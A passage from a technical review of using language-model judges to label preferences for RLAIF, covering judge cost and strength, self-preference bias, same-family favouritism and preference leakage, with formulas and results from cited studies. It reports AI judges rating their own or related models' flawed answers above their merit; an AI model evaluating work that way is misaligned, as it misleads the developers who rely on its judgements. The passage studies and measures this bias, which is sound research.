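| Predicted best and predicted worst | +12.7 | +31.2 |
| Qwen 3 32B over Qwen 3 0.6B, with no judge | +13.7 | +10.0 |

With the same judge, pairing a strong answer with a weak one instead of another strong one raised the policy's gain from 2.3 points to 12.7. Lee and colleagues found no effect nearly as large when they compared judges, although the scales differ.

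The pairs that needed no judge produced the best policy but the worst reward model. The policy's lead came from the chat benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, where another language model does the scoring. On the other three benchmarks, the "predicted best and predicted worst" pairs did slightly better (8.3 points against 7.7). The judge-free pairs also did much worse with two alternatives to DPO. Melikidze and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety, since every comparison involves the same two models.

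A policy that generates both answers can't produce quality gaps this wide. Two samples from one model are usually similar in quality, so a self-judge labeling the policy's own answers has to compare many closely matched pairs, and the accuracy of its labels matters more for those pairs.

### A judge that can also write the answers

A larger model can label the policy's answers, and it can also write answers for the policy to imitate. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) compared these two uses in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*. They trained a range of open models, including Llama, Mistral and Yi, in two ways on the same prompts. In the first, each model imitated GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then went through DPO on the rest with GPT-4 as the judge. In the second, each model imitated GPT-4's answers to all the prompts.

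Training on GPT-4's labels after imitating GPT-3.5 raised the win rate against a fixed older model by more than 10 points over imitating GPT-3.5 alone, for every model except the 7-billion-parameter Llama. But imitating GPT-4 alone did as well or better in every case, and adding GPT-4's labels to that brought no significant further gain.

If anything, the evaluation favoured the labels, because the same model, with the same prompt, labelled the training pairs and judged the final answers. Sharma and colleagues conclude that much of the benefit credited to AI feedback came from using a judge stronger than the model that wrote the example answers. They saw the same pattern when they replaced GPT-4 with Anthropic's Claude.

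Both judges were far stronger than the policies, so the experiment can't show how a self-judge would have done. It does suggest that a larger judge's labels help most when the policy was trained on mediocre examples. A developer who can query a larger model and is allowed to train on its answers should probably test imitating it before paying for labels. Someone training a frontier model has no stronger model to imitate, so preference labels may be the only way to improve on the training examples.

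### Benchmark scores and trained models

Developers often choose a judge by its score on a benchmark such as RewardBench 2, but a higher-scoring judge can produce a worse model. Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter reward model built on Llama 3.1, outscored Melikidze and colleagues' 235-billion-parameter Qwen judge on RewardBench 2. In early experiments, however, policies trained on Skywork-Reward-V2's labels were significantly worse, and the team chose the Qwen judge.

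The study doesn't explain this result. One reason may be that choosing the highest- and lowest-scored of 30 answers also tends to select those whose scores are most mistaken, and a benchmark with a few candidates per prompt wouldn't reveal such errors. The result is discouraging for anyone hoping to replace a large judge with a small specialised one. The Skywork model had the same size and ancestry as the policy, so it was the study's closest equivalent to a self-judge, although its developers had trained it heavily for scoring.

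A related Skywork model did well in *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The study trained three small policies to be harmless, using online DPO with several judges, and checked whether the policies kept their general abilities on seven standard benchmarks. With randomly chosen pairs, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork judge based on Qwen 3 raised average accuracy by 0.2 to 1.2 points, depending on the policy, and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini raised it by 0.1 to 0.5 points. A much weaker reward model, built on the older language model DeBERTa, cut accuracy by 5 to 12 points.

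The weak judge's average combines uneven results. For two of the policies, results varied so much between runs that a few runs probably collapsed while others were fine. On a different task, helpfulness, the same judge left the Llama policy's accuracy 2.2 points higher. The benchmarks also measure knowledge and reasoning, which the judges were not rewarding. Still, a judge too weak for the task can do real damage, and a judge stronger than Skywork brought no visible benefit on this measure.

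### What the labels cost

Labelling the 92,000 summary pairs once, with two queries per pair, takes 184,000 queries. Lee and colleagues used GPT-4's 2023 prices to estimate a cost of roughly 6 cents per pair. At that rate, labelling the whole dataset costs about $5,500, compared with about $62,000 for human labels. The developer can also reuse the labels in later runs.

Live scoring takes far more queries. Lee and colleagues trained on about 117,000 posts for eight passes, which comes to about 930,000 queries at one summary per post per pass. A second run would need as many again. Each query is shorter because it contains only one summary, but the team still chose its smallest model for live scoring to save compute.

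Collecting more labels from a small judge can make up for its random errors, but not for a consistent bias. By the earlier calculation, the large PaLM 2 judge is worth its price only if each of its labels costs less than 4.9 times as much as one of the small judge's. That calculation leaves out the cost of generating the extra pairs for the small judge to label.

Reasoning before each verdict can take more compute than using a larger model. Melikidze and colleagues ran their Qwen judge on 60,829 labeled pairs. It judged about 12,000 pairs an hour without reasoning and about 800 with it, or roughly 5 hours versus 76 for the full set. Reasoning also made the judge less accurate, as it matched the existing label on 73.5% of pairs instead of 76.7%. After reasoning, the judge usually put all its probability on a single score, so it could no longer separate answers of similar quality. Reasoning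 had slightly helped the PaLM 2 judge on summaries, so developers need to test its effect for each judge and task.

Careful selection of pairs can also reduce the number of labels needed, but it doesn't always save time overall. In the Melikidze experiments, 5,000 to 10,000 well-chosen pairs produced a better policy than 60,000 random ones. Oh and colleagues, who selected among answers from a single policy, found almost no gain in win rate over random choice, and their selection method made each training cycle about 20 times slower, at 181 seconds instead of 9. The gains probably differ because the Melikidze experiments used answers from 30 models of very different strength, which offer more to choose from than repeated samples from one model.

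A developer can also combine a fast judge with a stronger one that takes more compute. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used a fast reward model for the pairs where its uncertainty was low and sent the others to a strong language model. With the same number of calls to the strong judge, this scored higher on reward-model benchmarks than choosing at random which pairs to send. It also improved the policies trained with online feedback.

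Results for the two PaLM 2 judges give a rough estimate of what such a scheme might save. Suppose the small judge labels the 44% of pairs on which it picks the same response when the order is swapped, where it agrees with people about 79% of the time, and the large judge labels the rest. If the large judge agrees with people on 78% of those, overall agreement is about 78%, the same as if it had labelled every pair, with 44% fewer calls to the large judge. But the pairs left for the large judge are probably harder than average. If it agrees with people on only 70% of them, overall agreement drops to 74%.

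Routing works only if the first judge tends to be less certain when it is wrong. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that a model trained to predict the target labels with a suitable loss learns calibrated probabilities, while general-purpose language models report their uncertainty unreliably. A reward model like the one Xu and colleagues used has had that kind of training, but a frozen self-judge working from a prompt may not have. The self-judge's consistent errors are also the hardest to catch through routing, because a judge that always prefers the longer answer may be confident every time and never pass a pair on.

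## Do judges favour their own outputs?

A preference for their own writing would be a consistent error that affects self-judges in particular. A judge has self-preference bias if it favours its own text more than the text's quality, or the judge's general uncertainty, can explain. Early studies measured only how much judges favoured their own text, and researchers have since disagreed about how much of that preference is bias.

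Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had Llama 2 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 summarise news articles. Each model then compared its own summaries with those of the other two models and of human writers, without being told who wrote each one. All three models tended to favour their own summaries.

Some of that support looks undeserved. Suppose GPT-4 gives its own summaries an average score of 0.7 against GPT-3.5's, and GPT-3.5 gives its own 0.5 against GPT-4's. Both models judge the same summaries, so if they had the same standards, the two scores would add up to 1. Instead they add up to 1.2. In the experiment, the sum exceeded 1 for every pair of models. Either at least one model in each pair overrated its own summaries, or the two models had different standards and each wrote summaries that better met its own.

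### Self-recognition

In the same study, Panickssery and colleagues asked each model which of two summaries it had written. GPT-4 got this right 73.5% of the time. They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, using 500 articles, and accuracy rose above 90%. Across the fine-tuned versions, a model's preference for its own summaries rose roughly linearly with its ability to recognise them.

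The correlation suggests that models prefer their own text because they recognise it, but doesn't prove it. A second test labelled each summary with its source, then swapped the labels. On one of the two news datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to the summary that carried their own label. The swap made no clear difference to their choices on the other dataset, or to Llama 2's on either.

The team had no independent ratings of the summaries, so it couldn't rule out that a model preferred its own because they were better. Position bias was also severe. When the order of the summaries changed, GPT-4 reversed its preference on 25% of pairs, GPT-3.5 on 58% and Llama 2 on 89%.

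### Familiar text

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared models' judgments with human votes. They used conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers, and asked eight of the competing models to judge the same pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the human vote 94.5% of the time when people had chosen its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they had chosen the other answer. This difference of 52 percentage points was the largest of the eight. For three of the weaker judges the difference was negative, meaning they underrated their own answers.

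GPT-4's score of 0.520 is hard to interpret because people voted for GPT-4 on 88% of these pairs. When a model wins that often, many of its losses will be voters' mistakes. If voters choose the worse answer 5% of the time, a perfect judge would agree with more than 99% of GPT-4's wins but only 63% of its losses, and would score about 0.36 despite having no bias. If voters err 10% of the time, a perfect judge would score 0.78, well above GPT-4's score.

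Wataoka and colleagues also proposed a different cause, which is that judges favour text they find predictable. The usual measure is perplexity. For an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens to a prompt $x$, it is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t\,|\,x,y_{<t})\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability the judge assigns to each token given the ones before it. Perplexity is low when the judge would have expected most of the words. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, since the model wrote it by picking likely tokens.

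The researchers grouped pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity. Four of the six open judges favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did. For most judges, the effect was about the same whether or not they had written the answer. This suggests that self-preference is a side effect of a general preference for familiar text. However, the researchers couldn't test this explanation on GPT-4, the judge with the highest bias score, because they couldn't obtain its perplexities.

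Familiarity probably explains only part of judges' preferences. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) compared judges' preferences with perplexity on pairs that mixed languages and found correlations of only about −0.3 to −0.4, which means perplexity accounts for about 9% to 16% of the variation in preference.

### When a judge is right to prefer itself

A model that writes better answers than its rivals should often prefer its own. To separate this from bias, *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used tasks with answer keys: maths problems, factual multiple-choice questions and short programs. Eleven judges with 3 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen 2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, compared their own answers with those of the same seven rivals.

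Judges that did better on a task voted for their own answers more often, with correlations of about 0.8 on all three tasks. Most of those votes were correct. On maths pairs where exactly one answer was right, about 97% of Qwen 2.5 72B's votes for its own answers were correct.

Yet when its own maths answer was the wrong one, the same model still chose it 86% of the time. The two figures are compatible because the model's answer was seldom wrong. If the model is right in 960 of 1,000 such pairs and chooses its own answer in 95% of those, it correctly chooses its own answer 912 times. If it also chooses its own answer in 86% of the other 40 pairs, it does so wrongly only about 34 times. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would miss the problem, which is concentrated in the cases where the judge most needs correcting.

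### Separating bias from uncertainty

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, define the apparent bias as the judge's average vote for itself minus the share of pairs on which its answer really is better. Write $a$ for that share, which they call accuracy, $u$ for the judge's average probability of voting for itself when its answer is worse, and $v$ for the same probability when its answer is better. Then

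$$\text{bias} = (1-a)\,u - a\,(1-v)$$

The first term is unearned credit and the second is unrecognised merit. For example, a judge might give the better answer on 40% of pairs, and vote for itself with probability 0.35 when its answer is worse and 0.85 when it is better. Its unearned credit is 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.21 and its unrecognised merit is 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06, so the bias is 0.21 − 0.06 = 0.15. Equivalently, it votes for itself on 55% of pairs but has the better answer on 40%.

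A judge that flips a coin can also score above zero. If its answers are better on 40% of pairs, voting for itself half the time gives 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10. If its answers were better on 60% of pairs, the score would be −0.10. The formula measures how much a judge overrates itself, which may happen only because the judge can't tell which answer is better.

Roytburg and colleagues therefore added a control. They took pairs in which the judge's own answer was worse, replaced that answer with another model's answer that had also lost to the same rival, and asked the judge again. If the judge picks its own losing answer with probability 0.35 and the replacement with probability 0.31, only the difference of 0.04 counts as self-preference, because the question is equally hard for the judge both times and only the first pair includes its own answer.

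The team reran four earlier studies this way, including those by Panickssery et al. and Chen et al., with 16 models on nine datasets. On average, uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results lost statistical significance.

That average combines negative results for some judges with large positive results for others. The table shows results for Qwen 2.5 judges on AlpacaEval, a set of everyday requests, where Llama 3.1 70B wrote the better answer each time. The third column is the first figure minus the last.

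| Judge | Votes for its own worse answer | Votes for another model's worse answer | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 48.7% | 49.1% | −0.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 41.4% | 43.7% | −2.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 35.8% | 32.5% | 3.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 24.9% | 15.7% | 9.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 22.3% | 10.4% | 11.9 |

With four more rivals included, the 7B judge's difference is 4.9 points. The smallest judges choose almost at random, so their high rate of votes for their own answers involves no favouritism. Larger judges make fewer mistakes about both their own and other models' answers, but their mistakes about other models' answers fall faster with size. At 32 billion parameters, the judge is about twice as likely to accept a bad answer if it wrote the answer than if another model did.

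The trend with size appears on some other tasks, but not all. On the factual questions, the difference rose from 2.8 points for Qwen 2.5 3B to 19.3 for the 72B model. On maths, none of the four Llama judges favoured itself, even though two of them have 70 billion parameters. Gemma 2 9B had the largest difference on AlpacaEval, at 22.9 points, although it was compared with a different set of models.

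The results also depend on how closely the replacement answers match the originals in quality. Both lost to the same rival, but one may have lost narrowly and the other badly. A strong judge's losing answers probably lost narrowly, which could produce some of the rise in the table. The opposite error may explain why GPT-4 came out 18 to 23 points below zero on news summaries. Its replacements came from newer models such as DeepSeek-V3, whose summaries may have been better than GPT-4's even when they lost.

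On tasks with an answer key, the team could check the matching more strictly by using only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, so that only the wording and reasoning differed. Llama 3.3 70B and the two largest Qwen judges still favoured their own version by 8 to 13 points.

### Equal answers and authorship labels

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models favour their own answers over equally good ones. They collected answers from 20 models to 100 AlpacaEval prompts and had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score them out of 10. They treated two answers as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against equal ones, and the researchers measured how often it chose its own answer in both presentation orders. They subtracted a baseline from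 this rate, which was how often the same judge chose a given answer when two other models had written the pair.

Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured their rivals, and three showed almost no bias. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat favoured itself most (+0.307), and Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured its rivals most (−0.229). Neither the quality of a model's answers nor its skill at spotting clearly better ones predicted its bias. Larger judges weren't consistently more biased towards themselves than smaller ones in the same family. Gemma 3 scored +0.181 with 12 billion parameters and +0.152 with 27 billion.

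Each of the two outside answers takes a turn as the given answer, so the baseline should be about half the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same answer in both orders. This corrects for position bias but not for the judge's taste in style. A judge that likes bullet points and also writes them would still appear to favour itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 might likewise prefer a style it doesn't use.

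In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each pick 20 story elements from the same list of 200 ready-made sentences, 30 times. The models then rated one another's selections on a 7-point scale. Because the models wrote no prose, no judge could recognise its own phrasing, but a simple classifier could still identify a model from its choices half the time, compared with 10% by chance.

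Chae and colleagues found an average self-preference of 0.003 points after adjusting for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluding two judges that gave almost everything the same score. In raw scores, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points above other models', but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly.

The researchers then told the judges who had made each selection, sometimes falsely. The same selections scored 0.43 points higher when labelled "your own selection" than when credited to another language model, and all ten judges showed this effect. Who had actually made the selections had no detectable effect. In a follow-up on written research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points on a 10-point scale but slightly lowered feasibility scores.

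Chae and colleagues treat these results as evidence against the familiarity explanation, since each judge's own selections should have been the most familiar to it. The blind test seems to be weaker evidence than they suggest, because every selection used the same stock sentences in shuffled order and so differed little in predictability. The label effect is better evidence, because a label changes the score without changing the text. Developers can easily avoid this effect by not telling the judge who wrote an answer, though that is harder when a model reviews its own draft within the same conversation.

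### Tasks that a program can check

Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, tested that situation using IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as writing entirely in capitals. A model wrote a draft that broke an instruction, and the researchers found an edit that the program confirmed as a fix. The model then decided in the same conversation whether to accept the edit. A different model, which had not written the draft, also decided whether to accept it.

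Models rejected 15.3% of the good edits to their own drafts, while other models rejected 20.4%. The gap of −5.1 points has a 95% confidence interval from −12.9 to +2.7, so the models showed no sign of defending their own drafts. There were only 85 drafts, and the other models varied widely in strictness, so Guey and Bougault don't rule out effects smaller than about 13 points. All four models were mid-tier, and accepting an edit is a different task from choosing between two answers.

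Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 judges decide whether answers met individual requirements. When an answer had failed a requirement, they compared how often a judge wrongly passed its own answer with how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. On IFEval, 11 of the 12 judges passed their own failures more often, but only two results were statistically significant. These findings are reasonably consistent with those of the other IFEval study.

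The bias was much larger on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass its own failures as those of unrelated models, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B was 6 times as likely. But GPT-5 judged 97% of the tests correctly, and when a judge makes so few errors overall, a small number of errors about its own code can produce a very large ratio. Its failures also tend to be on hard problems, where any judge is more likely to make mistakes. Pombal and colleagues controlled for difficulty and judge quality, and report that judges still favoured themselves.

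They also found that self-preference on IFEval was clearly worse when a judge chose between two answers than when it scored one answer or checked a list of requirements. RLAIF often relies on choices between two answers.

### Rewording answers to hide the author

If recognition causes the bias, disguising the author should reduce it. Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested this on multiple-choice questions about long passages, where each model gave an answer and a short reason. In cases where the judge's answer was wrong and the rival's was right, they had a third model replace two words of the judge's answer with synonyms.

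Slightly rewording the judges' own answers made the judges worse at recognising them and better at rejecting them. Mistral Small, for example, picked the right answer in 33.5% of these cases, up from 26.8%, and Kimi K2 in 32.2%, up from 28.8%. Human raters saw no difference in quality between the original and reworded answers. The judges also reacted less to the same edits when another model had written the answer, so the edits seem to work mainly by hiding authorship.

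Mahbub and Feng then had the judge paraphrase the rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own style. They expected the bias to shrink again, but it grew, and so did self-recognition. The judge now relied on content and picked the answer it agreed with. Rewording can't hide that agreement without changing what the answer says. A judge that picks its own wrong answer because it believes it would presumably also pick anyone else's answer with the same mistake, so this isn't favouritism in the ordinary sense. It belongs more to the problem of judging questions that the judge can't answer.

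Style still had some independent influence. When the researchers attached a reason written by the judge to the rival's correct option, the three stronger judges became more likely to choose it, even though they had originally chosen a different one.

Using synonyms also has a drawback, because a judge that is less inclined to favour its own answer will sometimes reject it when it is right. Across all cases, including those where the judge's own answer was right, accuracy rose for six of nine judges but fell by 2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3, one of the strongest.

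Asking a judge to reason first may also reduce self-preference, but the evidence is mixed. Chen and colleagues found that long reasoning made judges less likely to back their own wrong answers. Roytburg and colleagues, using their stricter control, found that it lowered self-preference for some judges and raised it for others. Yang and colleagues had more success by making the judge choose a winner on each of five qualities, such as accuracy and clarity, and taking the majority. This cut the bias of four strongly biased models by 31.5% on average.

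### When the policy writes both answers

These experiments compare a judge's text with someone else's. In RLAIF the policy often writes both answers, and then a preference for "self" can't pick a winner. Suppose a self-judge rates two answers at $q_A$ and $q_B$ on merit and adds a bonus $s$ to anything it wrote. Its probability of choosing A is

$$\sigma\big((q_A+s)-(q_B+s)\big)=\sigma(q_A-q_B)$$

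The bonus cancels out. It also cancels out with live scores if the training algorithm compares each score with the average for the same prompt. The exception is when the bonus pushes many answers to the top of the scale, where the judge's scores no longer distinguish them.

A preference for familiar text doesn't cancel, because one model can write both a predictable answer and an unusual one. Let $\ell$ be an answer's average log-probability per token under the judge, which is the negative logarithm of its perplexity, and let $\lambda$ be the weight the judge puts on it. The probability of choosing A becomes

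$$\sigma\big(q_A-q_B+\lambda(\ell_A-\ell_B)\big)$$

If B is better by 0.5 but A is more predictable, with $\ell_A=-0.8$ and $\ell_B=-1.4$, an unbiased judge picks A 38% of the time. A judge with $\lambda=1$ picks A 52% of the time, so it favours the worse answer. The same thing happens if the self-recognition bonus is larger for answers more typical of the model.

For a strict self-judge, the familiar answers are those that the policy was already most likely to write. The effect on training is easiest to see with total log-probability instead of the average. If training maximises a reward $r$ minus $\beta$ times a penalty for drifting from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ (the KL divergence), the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r/\beta}$. Adding $\lambda\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ to the reward changes this to

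$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)^{\,1+\lambda/\beta}\;e^{r/\beta}$$

With $\lambda=\beta$, two equally good answers that started at 60% and 40% end up at 69% and 31%, so the policy becomes less varied without becoming better. A larger judge with the same bias would favour text that is predictable to it, and would pull the policy towards the kind of text it would write. None of the bias studies trained a policy on the labels they examined, so they don't show how strong either effect would be in practice.

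Self-preference in the strict sense becomes possible again when a dataset mixes answers from different models. Qwen 2.5 32B chose the worse answer 22.3% of the time when it had written that answer, and 10.4% of the time when another model had. At those rates, 10,000 pairs in which the judge wrote the worse answer would contain about 1,190 more wrong labels than if another model had written it, all favouring the judge's own answers.

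Picking the best of many answers makes this bias worse. If a judge's scores have random errors, and it adds half a standard deviation of those errors to its own answer's score, that answer's chance of beating an equally good one rises from 50% to 64%. Among 30 equally good answers from different models, its chance of coming first rises from 3.3% to about 8.4%, two and a half times what it should be.

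The simplest protection is to leave the judge's own answers out of the pool, or to have another model judge them. Leaving them out may not be enough if the judge also favours related models. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) examines this question with judges that never score their own text. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote among judges from five families reduced self-preference on IFEval but didn't remove it. A developer who safely uses a frozen self-judge during training should still switch to another judge when comparing the finished policy with a different company's model, because the two answers then come from different models.

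## Is a larger judge from the same family independent?

Developers who replace a self-judge with a larger model often choose one from the same family, such as Qwen 2.5 72B for a policy built on Qwen 2.5 7B. The larger model usually has more knowledge, but it may favor the same kind of writing as the policy and make some of the same mistakes. A judge has a family preference if it favors answers from other models in its family more than their quality justifies.

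### Comparing judges on the same answers

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues tested four families of open models at two sizes each: Llama 3.1 (70 and 8 billion parameters), Qwen 2.5 (72 and 7), Gemma 2 (27 and 9) and Yi 1.5 (34 and 9). Each family answered 194 open-ended prompts, giving six pairs of answers per prompt. A judge from each family then compared every pair in both orders, making 9,312 judgements in all.

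In the main run, the larger models were the judges. The study doesn't state which size of model wrote the answers, but it does state that no judge scored its own text, so the smaller models presumably wrote them. If so, the main run tests a larger judge scoring answers from a smaller model in the same family.

An answer scores 1 if the judge picks it in both orders, 0 if the judge rejects it in both, and 0.5 if the pick changes with the order. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers an average of 0.620. The two scores in each pair add up to 1, so a judge's average across the four families is always 0.5, and the Qwen judge must have given the other three families an average of 0.460. Qwen's answers also did best with the panel as a whole, so an unbiased judge would have favoured them too, and the 16-point difference does not by itself show strong favouritism.

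To remove the effect of answer quality, Awuni and colleagues kept the answers fixed and changed the judge. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 0.620, which is 7.6 points higher than the other three judges' average of 0.544.

The algebra shows why this works. Write judge $j$'s average support for family $c$ as

$$P(j,c) = 0.5 + b_c + \gamma_{jc}$$

where $b_c$ is how well the family's answers do with all judges and $\gamma_{jc}$ is the extra support from this particular judge. Both terms average to zero across families, and $\gamma$ also averages to zero across judges. Comparing a judge's support for its own family $f$ with its support for the other three gives $\tfrac{4}{3}(b_f+\gamma_{ff})$, which includes quality. Comparing the four judges' support for family $f$ gives $\tfrac{4}{3}\gamma_{ff}$, which doesn't.

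| Family | Support from its own judge | Average from the other judges | Lift, same answers (points) | Lift, same judge (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 0.543 | 0.459 | 8.4 | 6 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.620 | 0.544 | 7.6 | 16 |
| Yi 1.5 | 0.497 | 0.421 | 7.6 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.542 | 0.509 | 3.4 | 6 |

Yi looks unbiased in the uncorrected figures in the last column because its judge's favouritism only offset weak answers. After the correction, all four families show a lift, averaging 6.7 points.

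The correction doesn't account for differences in how often the judges change their pick when the order of a pair is swapped. The Gemma judge did so on 78.8% of pairs, and each of those pairs counts as 0.5. This pulls its support for every family towards 0.5, which could account for up to 4.1 of Gemma's 8.4 points. It can't explain the rest, because the Gemma judge's support for its own family was above 0.5.

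Awuni and colleagues also repeated the test with the smaller judges. The average lift was 4.6 points with compressed versions of the models. With full-precision versions on a smaller set of prompts, it was 6.6, compared with 6.2 for the larger judges. If the smaller models wrote the answers, this rerun measures self-judging, and using a larger judge from the same family instead did little or nothing to reduce favouritism.

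### Quality and familiar wording

The panel's votes might be a poor guide to quality, so the researchers also had people compare the answers. Two annotators who didn't know which model wrote each answer agreed on 266 of 400 pairs, and 248 of those had usable verdicts from all four judges. On these 248 pairs, the researchers estimated how much sharing a family raised the odds of a judge's support. The coefficient was 0.370, and it rose to 0.382 after accounting for the human verdict. It would have fallen if a difference in quality that people could see explained the family effect. However, the annotators disagreed on a third of the original pairs, so they may have missed smaller differences.

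The familiarity of the text explains more of the same-family effect. Judges assigned answers from their own family about twice the probability per token that they assigned other answers, with an average log-probability of −0.69 against −1.38. Adding average log-probability to the regression on the full dataset cut the same-family coefficient by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116.

This doesn't prove that familiarity causes 61% of the preference, because coefficients in this type of regression can change when researchers add a variable, even without any causal link. Something else, such as a clear style the family learned in training, could also make an answer both more predictable and better in the judge's view. A direct test would change how predictable an answer is while holding its quality fixed.

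The distinction matters for RLAIF because the policy writes both answers, so, as with self-judges, only the preference for predictable text can favor one answer over the other. The policy's typical wording is also predictable to a larger judge from the same family.

### How far the result extends

The judges' picks changed with the order of the answers on 55.4% of pairs. If a judge picks the answer it prefers with probability $p$ each time, independently, its two picks disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is at most 50%. The observed rate is higher, so some judges were choosing by position.

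Counting reversed pairs as 0.5 also hides any family preference on them. On pairs where the judge picked the same answer both times, the average lift was 21.1 points, but the steadier judges supply more of those pairs, so this isn't a better estimate for the whole panel. Across 72 variants of the analysis, the lift ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points, and removing the Qwen judge from the main version cut it to 3.7, so the lift's direction is much more certain than its size. The study also used only four families of older open models and didn't include maths or code.

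Other studies find that family preference is common but not universal. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) compared nine judges' scores with human ratings of the same answers and found that GPT and Claude judges overrated other models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge favoured a 7-billion-parameter model from its own family 2.8 points less than other judges did. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) found that models in some families favoured each other when judging image captions, possibly because they share components and training data.

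Pombal and colleagues repeated their self-preference test using answers from other models in the judge's family instead of the judge's own. A ratio of 1 means the judge wrongly passed failing answers from those models as often as failing answers from unrelated models. The table shows the largest judge in each family and adds HealthBench, a test of medical advice.

| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
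|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 1.04 | 1.10 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.06 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.11 | 1.20 | 0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.10 | 1.62 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5 | 1.16 | 11.91 | 1.37 |

Most of the ratios are close to 1, and on IFEval only those for Qwen and Llama are statistically significant. GPT-5's low error rate on code inflates its ratio of 11.91, as it did for self-preference. HealthBench has no answer key, so Pombal and colleagues used a majority vote of five judges, one from each family, as the reference. In most families, a larger model seems to be a fairly safe judge of a smaller one when a program can check the requirement, but a developer would usually run the program instead.

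### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour a model from another family if that model was trained on text written by the judge or a related model. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash each answer 30,000 prompts. They trained one copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers, then had GPT-4o and Gemini each compare the two trained copies.

For each student, let $w$ be its win rate according to the judge that taught it and $w'$ its win rate according to the other judge. With $m=(w+w')/2$, the judge's excess support for its student is

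$$\frac{w-m}{m}$$

and the leakage score is the average of this figure for the two students. If each student wins 60% of the time with its own teacher as judge and 40% with the other, $m$ is 50% and the score is 20%. Like the corrected measure of family preference, this compares different judges on the same answers.

Li and colleagues measured leakage when the judge and the model that wrote the training data were the same model, when one inherited from the other through training, and when they belonged to the same family.

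| Relation of the judge to the data's author | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

In the inheritance tests, a student of the judge generated the training data for a new student. The judge's favouritism carried over to the new student almost undiminished.

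In the same-series test, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Switching to a sibling judge removed more than half of the leakage, but more than a third remained. The judges in the last row, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, were older and weaker, so their low score may partly reflect noisier judgements.

A low score also doesn't prove that a judge is neutral. When Li and colleagues paired GPT-4o with Llama 3.3 70B, the score was about zero, but it was 16.4% when they paired Llama with Gemini. The score is near zero whenever two judges have the same favourite, so GPT-4o and Llama may have similar preferences.

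The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, so the leakage doesn't seem to depend on recognition. Style matters more. In a later test with Gemini 2.0 as the judge, rewriting the answers to remove their style cut leakage between GPT-4o's and Gemini's students from 17.5% to 9.0%.

Leakage was much weaker when the larger models only supplied labels, as in RLAIF. Li and colleagues had each larger model choose between two sampled answers, trained the students on those labels with DPO, and got a leakage score of 5.2%. Even so, a developer who trains a policy on labels from a larger model in the same family should not rely on that model, or a closely related one, to measure the improvement.

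### Shared mistakes

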